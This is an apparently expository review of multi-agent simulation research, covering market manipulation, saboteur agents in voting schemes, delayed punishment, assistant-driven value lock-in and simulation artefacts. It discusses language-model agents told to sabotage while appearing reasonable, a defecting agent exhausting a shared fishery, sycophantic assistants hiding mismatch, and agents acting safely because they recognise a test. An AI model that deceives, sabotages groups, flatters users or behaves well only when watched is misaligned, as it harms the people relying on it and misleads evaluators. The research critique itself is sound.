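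The definition of collapse adds to this impression. When Zhang and colleagues ignored price and liquidity and counted only the reach of the messages, they got the same boundaries at all six sizes. They also report that neither price nor liquidity alone passed its cut-off in half the runs at any setting, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. At four sizes, at least 11 of 12 runs collapsed at some setting. Every collapse requires price or liquidity to pass its cut-off, so one of them must have done so in at least six runs, which is half of the 12. Either way, the boundary seems to measure how many agents it takes to spread a harmful message through most of a network, and the market itself seems to have little effect on where it lies.

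This helps to reconcile the result with the opinion experiments, where conformity largely determined whether a group could get stuck. De Marzo and colleagues showed each agent every other agent's opinion, so reach was already at its maximum and only the agents' response could vary. In the market, an agent can't act on a message it never receives, however conformist it is. Conforming agents also follow their honest contacts, and more than 95% of agents are honest at the boundary. Even in De Marzo and colleagues' model, strong conformity makes a favoured opinion harder to overturn.

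Full visibility may also explain why the opinion model has no comparable size effect. Its tipping point is a ratio of stubborn to ordinary agents, so with the same conformity and bias, a group of 5,000 needs a hundred times as many stubborn agents as a group of 50. Something similar holds when agents meet at random in pairs. In Magistrali and Shani's forecasting model, k of the N agents are adversaries who always act in the harmful way, and the others do so with probability m. The chance that an honest agent's next partner acts harmfully is

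[(N − k − 1)m + k]/(N − 1).

If a quarter of the agents are adversaries and m is 10%, this chance is 34.5% in a group of 12 and 32.5% in a group of 1,200. The pressure from a given share of adversaries hardly changes with group size, and is slightly lower in the larger group. A direct test would be to rerun the market with every agent connected to every other and see whether conformity starts to matter and the size effect disappears.

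### Do other models and other schemes give the same result?

Zhang and colleagues repeated the sweep with no language models, with the usual number, and with twice as many. The exponents were 0.164, 0.181 and 0.190, so the language models seem to make little difference. But this check used only six seeds per setting, and all three 95% intervals include zero (−0.009 to 0.251 for the version with rules alone), so it cannot show on its own that market size matters. It also left out the market of 2,000, because none of the three versions reached a 50% collapse rate there at any tested share. This is another reason to doubt the 2.2% figure.

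They also replaced DeepSeek V3.2, the language model in the main runs, with five others, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.6. With each model, the boundary was between 5.25% and 5.5% in a market of 100 agents and between 2.6% and 2.8% in a market of 1,000. Some agreement was to be expected, because at the larger size the swap changes at most nine agents in a thousand. None of these results shows how markets run by language models behave.

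The ordinary traders' roles made more difference. When they all had the same role, the boundary in a market of 300 ranged from 3.8% to 6.5%, depending on the role.

The type of manipulation mattered even more. Zhang and colleagues tested three other schemes in markets of 300 and 1,000.

| Scheme | Harmful share at which collapse becomes common |
|---|---|
| Accounts with large followings promote an asset they are selling | between 0.3% and 1% |
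| Traders display orders they don't mean to carry out | between 10% and 15% |
| Traders fake a high volume of trade | none up to 12% |

In the last scheme, the highest severity in any run was 0.083, about a twelfth of the level that counts as a collapse. This shows only that these agents, following this strategy for 30 days, did not cause a collapse. Each scheme defines collapse differently, so the shares are not strictly comparable. Still, the scheme that needed the fewest harmful agents gave them the largest audiences, which is consistent with reach being important.

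### Saboteurs that stop sabotaging

*System level safety evaluations*, from a small research group called Equilibria Network, tested democratic institutions and reported a far more reassuring result. Ten language-model agents invested a shared pot of resources over 30 rounds, guided by noisy forecasts. The share of agents instructed to run the pot down while appearing reasonable ranged from 0% to 90%.

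The group compared three ways of deciding. In direct democracy every agent votes, in representative democracy elected agents decide, and in liquid democracy agents can hand their vote to another agent that has performed well. Decision-making broke down only when a very high share of the agents were saboteurs.

The saboteurs drifted towards cooperation despite explicit instructions to do the opposite, so the results are weak evidence that democracy is much sturdier than a market. Equilibria Network warns that without better ways of keeping agents in role, such tests might consistently underestimate coordinated threats.

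A simulation can make an institution look more robust than it is if the saboteurs don't always sabotage. Suppose an institution fails once half the votes are hostile. If saboteurs always cast hostile votes, it fails when they make up 50% of the agents. If they cast hostile votes only 60% of the time, it appears to hold until they make up about 83%. If they do so 55% of the time, it appears to survive even when 90% of the agents are saboteurs, because only 49.5% of the votes are hostile.

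A high breaking point in a direct democracy is suspicious because saboteurs who form a clear majority can outvote everyone else unless they split their votes. If the group still chooses well with that majority, the most likely explanation is that many saboteurs are voting for good investments.

Jonas Hallgren, the group's co-director, describes a study of the same three mechanisms in a later draft. Hallgren (2026), in *CI Lab*, attributes some of the resilience to a "bounded rationality cushion" but gives no numerical results. Hallgren warns on a personal website that the drafts there are "systematically overconfident". Without a record of how often the saboteurs voted against the group's interests, nobody can tell whether such a cushion limited the damage or the saboteurs had stopped trying to cause it.

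The drift probably comes partly from safety training. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well language models play characters ranging from heroes to villains. The models became less convincing as the characters became more villainous, and they struggled most with deceit, manipulation and selfishness, which are traits a saboteur needs. The study concerned fiction, though, and other things can also soften an agent over a long run, such as its growing record of reasonable-sounding messages.

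A single harmful agent can do great damage when researchers work harder to keep it in role. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) had four agents share a resource, such as a fishery, for 12 rounds. One agent followed an uncooperative plan, which the researchers updated during the run. They report that the resource ran out within one to seven rounds.

The fishery experiment is not fairly comparable with the voting experiment, because a fishery has no vote that could stop one agent from taking too much. Some groups were also fragile to begin with. Fully cooperative groups always lasted 12 rounds with two GPT models, but only a fifth did with Llama 3.3 70B, and none did with Mistral 7B.

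A comparison within the study is more informative because it kept the same fishery and language model and changed only how the uncooperative agent was prepared. With a single unchecked plan, a combined score for the group's health fell to 51.1% of its normal level. When Kulshreshtha and colleagues checked several plans and chose the best, the score fell to 23.0%. Running only the first version would have made the group seem about twice as healthy under attack.

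The market experiment largely avoids this drift because most of its harmful agents follow written rules, which do not soften over time. These agents also cannot improve their strategy, so a more capable attacker might need fewer than 44 agents in a market of 2,000. If weak adversaries break a system, stronger ones probably can too, but a system that withstands weak adversaries may still be vulnerable to a better attack.

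Researchers can check for this by recording what each saboteur does and plotting failures against the share of actions that were hostile. They can also add a control group of scripted saboteurs that always vote for the worst option. If an institution survives when 80% of its agents are language-model saboteurs but fails when 50% are scripted ones, its apparent strength came from the models' tendency to avoid harmful actions.

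## What failures appear when no agent is trying to do harm?

A market can also break down without any saboteurs. In the restaurant model, each assistant only tries to get its user a table, yet some people still go without dinner. Researchers have mapped such failures in several larger simulations. The causes include firms that dismiss workers faster than they hire them, regulators that react late, assistants that keep relying on outdated information about their users, and rules about who talks to whom.

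### An economy that needs no outside shock

Mark-0, the toy economy with sudden crises, is a simplification of a larger model, Mark I, in which households, firms and a bank all follow written rules. In *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models*, Gualdi, Tarzia, Zamponi and Bouchaud swept the bank's baseline interest rate to find out why unemployment in Mark I fluctuated so much. Unemployment stayed low until the rate reached about 2.1%, then jumped to 100%.

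Under the rules, firms borrow less only when their interest rate is above 5%. A firm whose debt is ℓ times its cash pays 1 + ln(1 + ℓ) times the baseline rate, so even at a baseline of 2.1%, a firm with three times as much debt as cash pays 5%. Above 5%, a firm can't borrow enough to hire everyone it wants, but nothing comparable slows dismissals.

Mark-0 drops the interest rate and keeps only this asymmetry. A firm that could sell more than it makes closes a fraction η₊ of the gap by hiring, and a firm that makes too much closes a fraction η₋ by dismissing workers. Suppose η₊ is 0.3 and η₋ is 0.5. A firm that is ten workers short in one quarter and has ten too many in the next hires three and dismisses five. The people who lose their jobs spend less, other firms sell less, and the economy winds down until nobody works. With no debt limit and small adjustments, the boundary is at

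η₊/η₋ ≈ 1 − γ(2 + β)²/[2(1 + β)].

Here γ is the largest price change a firm makes in one step, and β measures how strongly shoppers prefer cheaper firms. With γ = 0.1 and β = 2, the economy collapses if firms hire workers less than about 73% as fast as they fire them.

Gualdi and colleagues mapped Mark-0's four phases by varying the hiring ratio and the debt limit in an economy of 5,000 firms. The crises recur because firms lose money on average and drift together towards the debt limit. When the weakest go bankrupt, households bear most of the cost and spend less, which pushes more firms over the limit. The failed firms then restart with fresh cash at about the same time, so they also get into financial trouble together.

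Whether the crises occurred depended on who paid for bankruptcies. Households bear the cost of a bankruptcy with probability f, and otherwise a healthy firm takes over the debt. When Gualdi and colleagues varied f in an economy where firms hire three times as fast as they dismiss, the crises disappeared at values of 0.81 and below. An emergency measure that raised the debt limit from 2 to 10 whenever unemployment passed 10% worked less well, making the crises milder but more frequent.

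The collapse into mass unemployment surprised Gualdi and colleagues, as the crisis phase did. But the collapse doesn't depend on interaction between firms, because it still happens when a single firm represents the whole business sector. That version has no crises because it has no bankruptcies.

A real economy would probably never settle into one of these phases. If a step represents a quarter of a year, as Gualdi and colleagues suggest, each Mark I run lasted 37,500 years. Even a stable economy whose firms adjust quickly needs about 200 steps, or 50 years, to settle, and no real economy keeps the same rules for hiring and lending that long. Gualdi and colleagues raise this problem and limit their claims to the models.

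### Did the sweep vary the right parameters?

Gualdi and colleagues chose the axes of their map by hand. Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues looked for a systematic way to choose them in *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models* (2021), using a version of Mark-0 with 14 parameters. From a given setting, they moved each parameter up and down by about 10% and recorded how much the path of unemployment changed. They then calculated which combinations of parameters have the largest effect ("stiff" directions) and which have almost none ("sloppy" directions). With 20 seeds, this takes 14 × 2 × 20 = 560 runs per setting.

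When only two parameters varied, the stiffest direction generally pointed along the shortest path to a phase boundary. When all 14 varied, the calculation also showed that the share of their money that households spend affects the phases, an effect the earlier study had missed. Many stiff directions combine several parameters, so a search that changes one parameter at a time could miss them.

The next step was to search for phases by repeatedly moving along the stiffest direction. According to the abstract, this recovers every kind of unemployment dynamics, but the detailed results are weaker. With two parameters, the search needed about 640 runs, compared with 580 for a Latin hypercube that found all four phases. The stiffest-direction search also often missed the crisis phase, which occupies only small pockets of the map. With 14 parameters, the most successful starting point from the smaller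 searches no longer led to full employment, and another starting point never led out of partial unemployment.

Naumann-Woleske and colleagues attribute part of the problem to their measure of change. It compares unemployment at each time step, so it registers a large difference even if the same crises only come slightly earlier. Bouchaud expects the method to work for agent-based models in general, but so far it seems better at explaining a known boundary than at finding a small, unexpected phase.

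### Punishment that arrives late

A regulator or a content moderator usually acts on information about the past. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, asked whether this delay alone can destabilise a population. Agents gain a from breaking a rule, and an institution imposes a cost C on rule-breakers with a probability p that rises with the share of agents who break it. The institution sees that share, x, as it was Δ steps ago. The share changes at the rate

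x(1 − x)[a − C·p(x(t − Δ))].

Rule-breaking is in balance when p = a/C, because the expected punishment, pC, then equals the gain, a. Near that point, a small deviation u changes at the rate −b·u(t − Δ), where b is the strength of the correction and Δ is the delay. With no delay (Δ = 0), any such deviation shrinks.

Now suppose that rule-breaking swings up and down and the response is a quarter of a cycle late. The heaviest punishment, which responds to the last peak, arrives when rule-breaking has already returned to its balance point, and pushes it below. The lightest punishment arrives on the way back up and lets it overshoot. Each swing therefore causes the next. The wave u = cos(bt) sustains itself in this way when bΔ = π/2, so the critical delay is

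Δ_c = π/(2b).

When the delay exceeds a critical value, small swings grow until they reach a steady size. The more abruptly the institution switches from tolerance to punishment, the less delay it can have before this happens. In Itkin's numerical example, the critical delay is 0.47 time units, and making the switch twice as abrupt cuts it to about 0.25.

Itkin then simulated 240 agents in six communities. At each of 500 steps, every agent chose loyal, moderate or radical behaviour. Fixed agents chose at random with constant probabilities. Reactive agents followed a simple threshold rule and had no memory. Learning agents recorded how well each action had worked in each of 36 situations. Itkin tested each kind of agent at five delays, with 50 seeds per combination, for a total of 750 runs. The table shows the share of runs that Itkin classed as "runaway", meaning more than 40% of agents were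 radical at some point in the second half of the run.

| Delay in steps | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

For reactive agents, the change is abrupt. At a delay of two steps, 90% of runs were stable, but at three steps 62% ran away. Fixed agents are built to ignore the punishment, so its delay does not affect them.

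The theory predicted the instability, and earlier work had found similar oscillations in related models. Learning agents coped better with delay than reactive ones did, which Itkin presents as the counterintuitive result. No forecasts were on record, so it is hard to say how many people would have expected the opposite.

Itkin's explanation is that learners remember past punishment and so don't exploit every quiet moment. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate memory. The learners also acted at random 8% of the time, and each had its own table, so they may have been less likely to all move at once. Giving each reactive agent a slightly different threshold and some random actions would help separate the two explanations. With no delay, the learners were less reliable than the reactive agents. About 42% of the learners' runs were stable and most of the rest oscillated, while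 all of the reactive agents' runs were stable.

"Runaway" is also a strong word for what happened. The share of radical agents swung widely, but they did not take over, as their average share never exceeded 30% in the second half of these runs. Raising the cut-off from 40% to 50% lowers the figure for reactive agents at a delay of 20 from 96% to 64%, but does not change the order of the three kinds of agent.

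### Assistants that pull their users towards the past

In the value lock-in model of Tomašev and colleagues, users' values lag behind conditions after sudden changes, much as they do during steady ones. The main simulations paired each of 1,000 users with an assistant and represented values in 60 dimensions, 40 that concerned everyone and 20 that concerned only a local community. Tomašev and colleagues swept α, the strength of the assistant's pull, against λ, the speed at which it updates its picture of the user. After each sudden change, they counted the steps until the population regained 90% of its former utility, a score for how well people's values suit current conditions. Recovery was slow when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

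The simplified version without neighbours or noise shows why. A person who learns from experience at the default speed (w = 0.05) closes half the gap after a shock in about 14 steps. With an assistant at α = 0.5 and λ = 0.05, this takes about 146 steps, because the assistant remembers the old values and keeps pulling the person back towards them. If the assistant learns ten times as fast, it takes 27 steps. The recovery time changes smoothly with both parameters, so the slow region isn't a separate phase in this version, though a 90% cut-off can make its edge look sharp.

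Users might be expected to abandon an assistant that holds them back. In the model, however, they judge it by how closely it matches their present values. They rely on it with probability

P = exp[−γ(1 − s)d²],

where d is the distance between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them, γ is the user's sensitivity to a mismatch, and s measures sycophancy, which hides part of the mismatch. Suppose conditions move in one direction at the default speed of 0.002 per step, with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.05 again. The assistant's picture trails the user by only 0.04, so at the default γ = 5 an honest assistant keeps its user 99% of the time. Meanwhile, the user's values trail conditions by 0.44. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

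Sycophancy matters more when the picture is badly out of date. At d = 0.5, the user relies on an honest assistant 29% of the time and on one with s = 0.8 about 78% of the time. But reliance affects only how well the pair performs. The assistant influences the user's values just as strongly even if the user has almost stopped using it, so the model can't show whether sycophancy makes lock-in worse.

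In the main model, diversity falls because people influence each other, not because of AI. If two people have ideal values of +1 and −1, and influence each other as strongly as experience influences each of them, they settle at +1/3 and −1/3 in unchanging conditions. Adding assistants doesn't change this result, because each assistant's picture of its user eventually matches the user, and the assistant then stops shifting the user's values. Assistants do reduce diversity in an extension where developers give them all the same values.

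Tomašev and colleagues also let the environment respond to people. If institutions partly follow what the population currently values, people who lag behind also slow the institutions down. The speed of change becomes

v = v₀/[1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)],

where v₀ is the speed that outside forces alone would produce and κ is how strongly institutions follow the population. With κ equal to w, change runs at half speed without assistants and at a twelfth of its speed with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.05.

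Little of this is surprising if assistants pull people towards their earlier values, but that assumption is the weakest part of the study. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models changed people's opinions, but these don't show that the change is towards earlier values. In one of them, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, so the AI moved people away from views they already held. The study's model also counts any distance from current conditions as a loss, so a population that resisted a harmful new norm would score badly.

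### A norm that spreads in pairs but not in threes

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93.5% of posts on the network received no reply. A few very active agents dominated the discussions that did form, surrounded by others that rarely took part in anything else. Lu and colleagues argue that this star-shaped pattern, rather than a lack of ability, prevents the agents from acting collectively.

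They tested how interaction structure affects the spread of a norm among 100 simulated agents that follow written rules. The agents also play a public goods game, but the norm spreads by a separate rule. In two of the four structures, agents meet in pairs, either at random or only if both are willing. In the other two, they meet in random groups of three or five. They ran each structure 20 times at each of 13 initial shares of adopters, from 1% to 50%, for a total of 1,040 runs of 500 rounds each.

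When 5% of agents started with the norm, it reached about 91% of the population in random pairs and 92% in willing pairs, but only 1.6% in groups of three and 0.3% in groups of five. In groups of three, final adoption jumped as the initial share rose. With 10% initial adopters, runs ended close to either 1% or 96%, and none finished between 30% and 70%. With 15%, the norm reached 96.6%. A harmful norm that spread this way would look contained until slightly more agents adopted it. The jump was foreseeable, since Lu and colleagues borrowed the mechanism from earlier work that had proved such jumps possible.

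They say they changed only the structure, but they also changed the adoption rule. In pairs, an agent that meets an adopter adopts the norm with 5% probability. In groups of three, an agent always adopts the norm if both others have it, and otherwise stays as it is. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of group size from the effect of needing two adopters instead of one.

The published rules also don't seem to produce the published result. With five adopters among 100 agents and about three meetings per agent in each round, pairs should produce roughly 0.7 new adopters in the first round, and about 133 random groups of three should produce roughly 0.8. The norm should start to spread about equally fast in both, yet in groups of three it shrank from 5% to 1.6%. The only way to drop the norm in the published description is a 1% mutation rate, which is far too low to explain this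 decline. The program probably contains another rule, and the sudden boundary may depend on it.

Even if the result is correct, it only weakly supports the argument about Moltbook. None of the 1,040 runs included star-shaped discussions, and the norm spread most easily in pairs, where there is no group discussion. Moltbook's data are also hard to interpret, because 66% of its active accounts showed at least one sign of being coordinated puppets. With only one such platform to study, Lu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the pattern comes from the agents or from how the site ranks and displays posts.

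In a further experiment, the researchers put 22 language models into pairs, stars, threes and fives. The share of agents that adopted the norm ranged from about 0% with one model to about 100% with others under identical conditions. The measure of how equally agents take part was almost the same for every model, which the researchers present as evidence that the bottleneck doesn't depend on the model. But they had assigned the agents to the groups, so this measure had little room to differ.

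### Which of these failures need AI?

| Mechanism | Main parameters swept | Failure | Foreseen? | Does it need AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms hire slowly and fail together | Hiring ratio, debt limit | Mass unemployment or recurring crises | No | No |
| Punishment arrives late | Delay, kind of agent | Large swings in rule-breaking | Yes, except perhaps the advantage of learners | No |
| Assistants remember old values | Strength of pull, learning speed | Slow adaptation | Yes | No, but it needs a persistent adviser for each person |
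| Norms spread through groups | Group structure, initial adopters | Sudden spread above a threshold | Yes | No, but with language models the outcome varies by model |

None of the four main simulations contains a language model, and people, firms or simple programs that followed the same rules would produce the same results. The mathematics also applies to systems other than societies. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) compares Mark-0's waves of bankruptcies to activity spreading through neurons, where the corresponding phase is an epileptic seizure.

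AI could still make these failures more likely by changing the parameters. In Itkin's theory, stability depends on the delay multiplied by the speed at which the population responds. If AI agents do everything ten times as fast as people, a regulator that takes one day to react to them has the same effect on stability as one that takes ten days to react to people. AI personal assistants could likewise give millions of people an adviser with a long memory, which few have now.

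AI agents may also resemble these simulated populations more closely than people do. Gualdi and colleagues expect real business cycles to be less regular than those in Mark-0, partly because the simulated firms all adjust at the same speed, unlike real ones. Thousands of copies of one AI model, running with the same instructions, might well adjust at the same speed and react to the same threshold.

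The mechanisms can also need opposite remedies. If Itkin's explanation is right, a long memory helps agents cope with late punishment, because it stops them from reacting to every change in the signal. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, a long memory causes the lock-in, and assistants do less harm when they forget quickly. A developer who set an agent's memory length by sweeping only one of these models could make the other failure worse.

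## Can a surprising result be a fault of the simulation?

It can, and a search for surprises is especially likely to find faults, because faults tend to make a simulation behave unexpectedly. Suppose a sweep turns up 100 phases, five of which come from faults. If half of the faulty phases and one in twenty of the sound ones would surprise a panel of experts, the panel will find about seven phases surprising, and two or three of those will be faulty. Faults account for 5% of all the phases but about 34% of the surprising ones.

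Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, distinguish two kinds of fault. An *error* is a mismatch between what the developer thinks the program does and what it does, such as when a loop that should update every agent skips some of them. Arithmetic can also cause errors, because computers round most decimal fractions. A typical computer calculates 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 as slightly less than zero, so a simulated firm that spends exactly what it has could go bankrupt.

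An *artefact* can appear in a program that does what its developer intended. Every simulation needs some choices that have nothing to do with the theory, such as dividing a landscape into squares, in order to run. If a result disappears when the squares become hexagons, the grid was producing it, and the developer was wrong about the cause.

### Cooperation that depended on a clock

The classic dispute about an artefact began in 1992, when Martin Nowak and Robert May published a simulation in which cooperation survived among players with no memory and no strategy. Each square of a grid holds one player, which either always cooperates or always defects. In every generation, each player plays a prisoner's dilemma with its eight neighbours and with itself. A player facing a cooperator earns 1 if it cooperates and b, which is more than 1, if it defects. A player facing a defector earns nothing.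 Each square then takes the type of the highest scorer among its current player and the eight neighbours, and all the squares change at the same time.

If the players met at random, the defectors would always earn more and take over. On the grid, when b is between 1.8 and 2, neither strategy takes over. A defector at the corner of a large block of defectors touches five cooperators and scores 5b, more than the 9 points of a cooperator surrounded by cooperators, so the block grows at its corners. A defector on a straight edge touches only three cooperators and scores 3b, less than the 6 points of the cooperator opposite, so the block shrinks along its edges. A single defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators grew into symmetrical, constantly changing patterns resembling a Persian carpet. From almost any starting arrangement, the share of cooperators settled at around 32%.

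A year later, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, Huberman and Glance repeated the single-defector run but updated one randomly chosen player at a time. Within about a hundred generations, every player was a defector. The same happened from any start with at least one defector. They argued that social systems rarely have a global clock that makes everyone act at once, so a simulation with such a clock can produce patterns that don't occur in reality.

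The timing of updates matters, probably because a defector that converts alone raises the scores of the defectors beside it. With b at 1.9, defectors on a long straight side score 5.7 and the cooperators opposite them score 6. If everyone updates together, the whole row of defectors becomes cooperators. If only one defector updates and converts, the defectors on either side of it gain a fourth cooperating neighbor and their scores rise to 7.6. The highest-scoring cooperators adjacent to the convert now have 7, so it returns to defecting at its next update. The sides therefore stop retreating, while the corners, where defectors score 9.5 against the cooperators' 9, continue to advance.

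Huberman and Glance also found that cooperation came back if players updated one at a time but used out-of-date scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation survived.

Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied in 1994. They scattered the players irregularly, made the winner of each square partly random, and replaced simultaneous updating with continuous updating. These changes destroy the symmetrical carpets, but cooperators and defectors still coexisted over a broad range of b. According to *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008), later work found Huberman and Glance's effect only in particular versions of the prisoner's dilemma or among players with short memories. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) examined the question thoroughly and concluded that an effect of update order is "the exception rather than the rule".

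The exceptions can be large, though. In the snowdrift game, a player whose partner defects still does better by cooperating. EvoLudo, a website about evolutionary games, gives an example in which players who mix at random cooperate about 30% of the time. Putting them on a grid lowers this to about 10% if they update simultaneously, but raises it if they don't.

So Huberman and Glance were right about the runs they repeated, but their result did not extend to cooperation on grids in general. Researchers can avoid this kind of dispute by treating update order as a parameter. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009) varied the probability that each player updates at a given step, from near zero to one, and found evidence of a sudden transition within that range. Grilo and Correia, in *Asynchronous Stochastic Dynamics and the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, recommend testing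 intermediate cases, since real societies probably lie between the two extremes. For AI agents, the right choice depends on the system. Agents that a scheduler starts every hour begin at the same time, while agents that answer customers' messages act at different times.

### Where else do artefacts come from?

Several results from earlier sections depended on similar choices.

| Source of the fault | Example | Useful check |
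|---|---|---|
| Code error | Qian's program could not read most of the agents' bets and replaced them with even ones | Read the raw output, and have someone else rebuild the program |
| Update order | Nowak and May's carpets | Update one agent at a time, then a few at a time |
| Grid shape | A result that appears on squares but not on hexagons | Use another grid or a network |
| Small population | A word that wins by chance in a group of five | Repeat with several larger populations |
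| Short runs | Malarz and Wołoszyn's region of many opinions, which shrank in longer runs | Run for ten times as long |
| Cut-off | A steep rise in market collapses while severity rose smoothly | Plot the underlying score and move the cut-off |
| Confounded parameters | Lu and colleagues' groups of three, which also had a different rule for adopting a norm | Change one thing and hold the other fixed |

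Small populations, short runs and cut-offs don't always produce artefacts. If the real system has five agents and runs for a week, a result that occurs only with five agents and a one-week run is a genuine prediction about that system. The result becomes an artefact when the researcher attributes it to something other than those conditions.

### A peak that rests on one run

According to the Yerkes–Dodson law in psychology, performance is best under moderate stress. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put 16 agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a 9 × 9 grid where they could gather food, trade, fight or rest. Each agent consumed food every turn as upkeep and died when its food ran out. Trade peaked at a medium upkeep, and Pasichnyk concluded that cooperation follows the Yerkes–Dodson curve.

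The study had 22 runs. Two checked that the program worked, and 13 were an early sweep of upkeep from 0 to 15. The number of food and token sites also changed during that sweep, so it cannot separate the effect of upkeep from the effect of scarcity. Pasichnyk recognised this and did six more runs with resources held constant. The remaining run tested a different kind of pressure. The table shows the six controlled runs, with trades per turn calculated from the published totals.

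| Upkeep | Trades | Turns | Trades per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 60 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 12 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 |

The peak of 29 trades comes from a single run. Pasichnyk points out that the two runs at an upkeep of 2 gave similar results, but this is weak evidence of how much results vary at 5, where agents are much closer to starvation. The second run at 2 was meant to use an upkeep of 3, but a configuration error gave it the default, so the curve has no point at 3.

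The deaths of agents are a simpler explanation for the fall in trades on the right-hand side than a loss of cooperation. At an upkeep of 7, the game ended after 20 turns because nearly everyone had died. Until then, the agents made about twice as many trades per turn as at an upkeep of 2. Trading and communication also made up a larger share of their actions at 7 than at any other level. Pasichnyk disregards this share because the total number of actions falls as agents die, but the same deaths also reduce the number of trades.

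Entropy, a measure of how varied the agents' actions were, rose steadily with upkeep, although the paper reports that extreme pressure makes behaviour collapse. Pasichnyk also dismisses this rise as an artefact of the small number of actions in short games. But a small sample usually makes measured entropy slightly too low, so it doesn't explain the rise well. The collapse was clearest at an upkeep of 8 or more, in the early sweep with changing resources. In the controlled runs, the agents' behaviour may really have become more varied.

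In the remaining run, agents competed to reproduce instead of struggling to survive, and there were no attacks, compared with 76 in one of the survival runs. The reproduction run also had a smaller grid, fewer turns and new actions, so the type of pressure may not explain the lack of attacks.

The 22 runs cost between $50 and $100 in total. At the same cost per run, ten runs at each upkeep from 2 to 7 would have cost roughly $140 to $270 and shown whether the peak was real.

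### Agents that recognise the experiment

Language models add further kinds of fault, because they have read about many of the experiments that researchers run on them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, propose six requirements for simulations that use language models to represent people:

- **Profile:** agents differ in background or personality.
- **Interaction:** agents respond to each other, and not to figures that the researcher supplies.
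- **Memory:** agents keep a record of what has happened and build on it.
- **Minimal control:** instructions do not push agents towards the expected result.
- **Unawareness:** agents cannot tell what the experiment is testing.
- **Realism:** researchers compare the results with data about real people.

Zhou and colleagues selected 42 studies and could check 34 of them. Only three met all six requirements. When they showed five language models the studies' prompts and asked what the experiments were about, the models answered correctly nearly half the time. This does not prove that an agent infers the purpose when nobody asks. The models also classified 65.3% of the prompts as steering the agents too much, but this figure is probably too high because the models often counted ordinary personality descriptions as steering.

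The more convincing evidence comes from five experiments that Zhou and colleagues repeated with changes.

| Experiment | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of believers fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Added personalities and hid the other agents' relationships | Share of "balanced" groups fell from 61% to 34% |
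| Message passed down a chain | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | Message drifted from the original faster |
| Following the crowd | Replaced a tally of other agents' answers with a conversation | Agents changed their answers less often |
| Growth of a friendship network | Replaced friend counts with conversations | The expected pattern became clearer |

The fake-news experiment is the clearest example of a simulation artefact, since the original prompt told agents to be biased and the researchers then observed bias. But a third of the agents believed the news even without that instruction, so part of the effect remained. Zhou and colleagues also changed five words at a time in each version of the prompt, and the difference between the versions persisted.

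The friendship experiment shows how recognition can affect behaviour. It tests the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory, under which "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". With the original prompts, agents often mentioned the theory in their reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues tested their changes separately, hiding the purpose had the largest effect, and conversation alone had hardly any. But the new version also used software to classify whether agents liked each other from their wording, and classification mistakes could have made some balanced groups look unbalanced.

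In the crowd experiment, it is less clear that either version is wrong. An agent that reads "ten others chose A" is in a different situation from one that has to work this out from a discussion. Real agents may face both situations. For instance, they face the first when a website shows how many people liked a post. In the friendship-network experiment, the result got stronger after the redesign. The original found that popular agents attract more friends, but its researchers had to shuffle the agents' names to get a realistic network. The redesigned version did not need the shuffling, and a standard curve fitted its distribution of friends better (R² rose from 0.56 to 0.93).

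All the repeated experiments used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so the size of these effects in current models is unknown. Zhou and colleagues intended the six principles for claims about human societies. A sweep that studies AI agents for their own sake may be right to use identical agents, since the real ones may be copies of one model. Minimal control and unawareness still matter in such a sweep. If agents behave well only because they recognise a test, the sweep will label a dangerous phase as safe.

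One way to keep agents unaware is to tell them only what they would know in the situation. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates competing AI companies, the companies' prompts do not mention the regulator's interventions, so the agents find out about them only from their effects.

### Small changes of wording

A language model can also respond to details that the researcher considers meaningless. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same persona presented in different formats. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain format and 23.0% with a descriptive one. Each figure is the average of 30 runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

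Ye and colleagues then tested whether interaction between agents increases or reduces this sensitivity. The change of format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points against four simple programs, such as one that copies its opponent's last move, and by 75 points against another GPT-5.2 agent. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it for DeepSeek V3.2. Retaliation could explain the increases, since one extra defection can provoke another. Part of the gap may also come from the choice of programs, because one of them always defects, which gives an agent little reason to cooperate however its persona is formatted.

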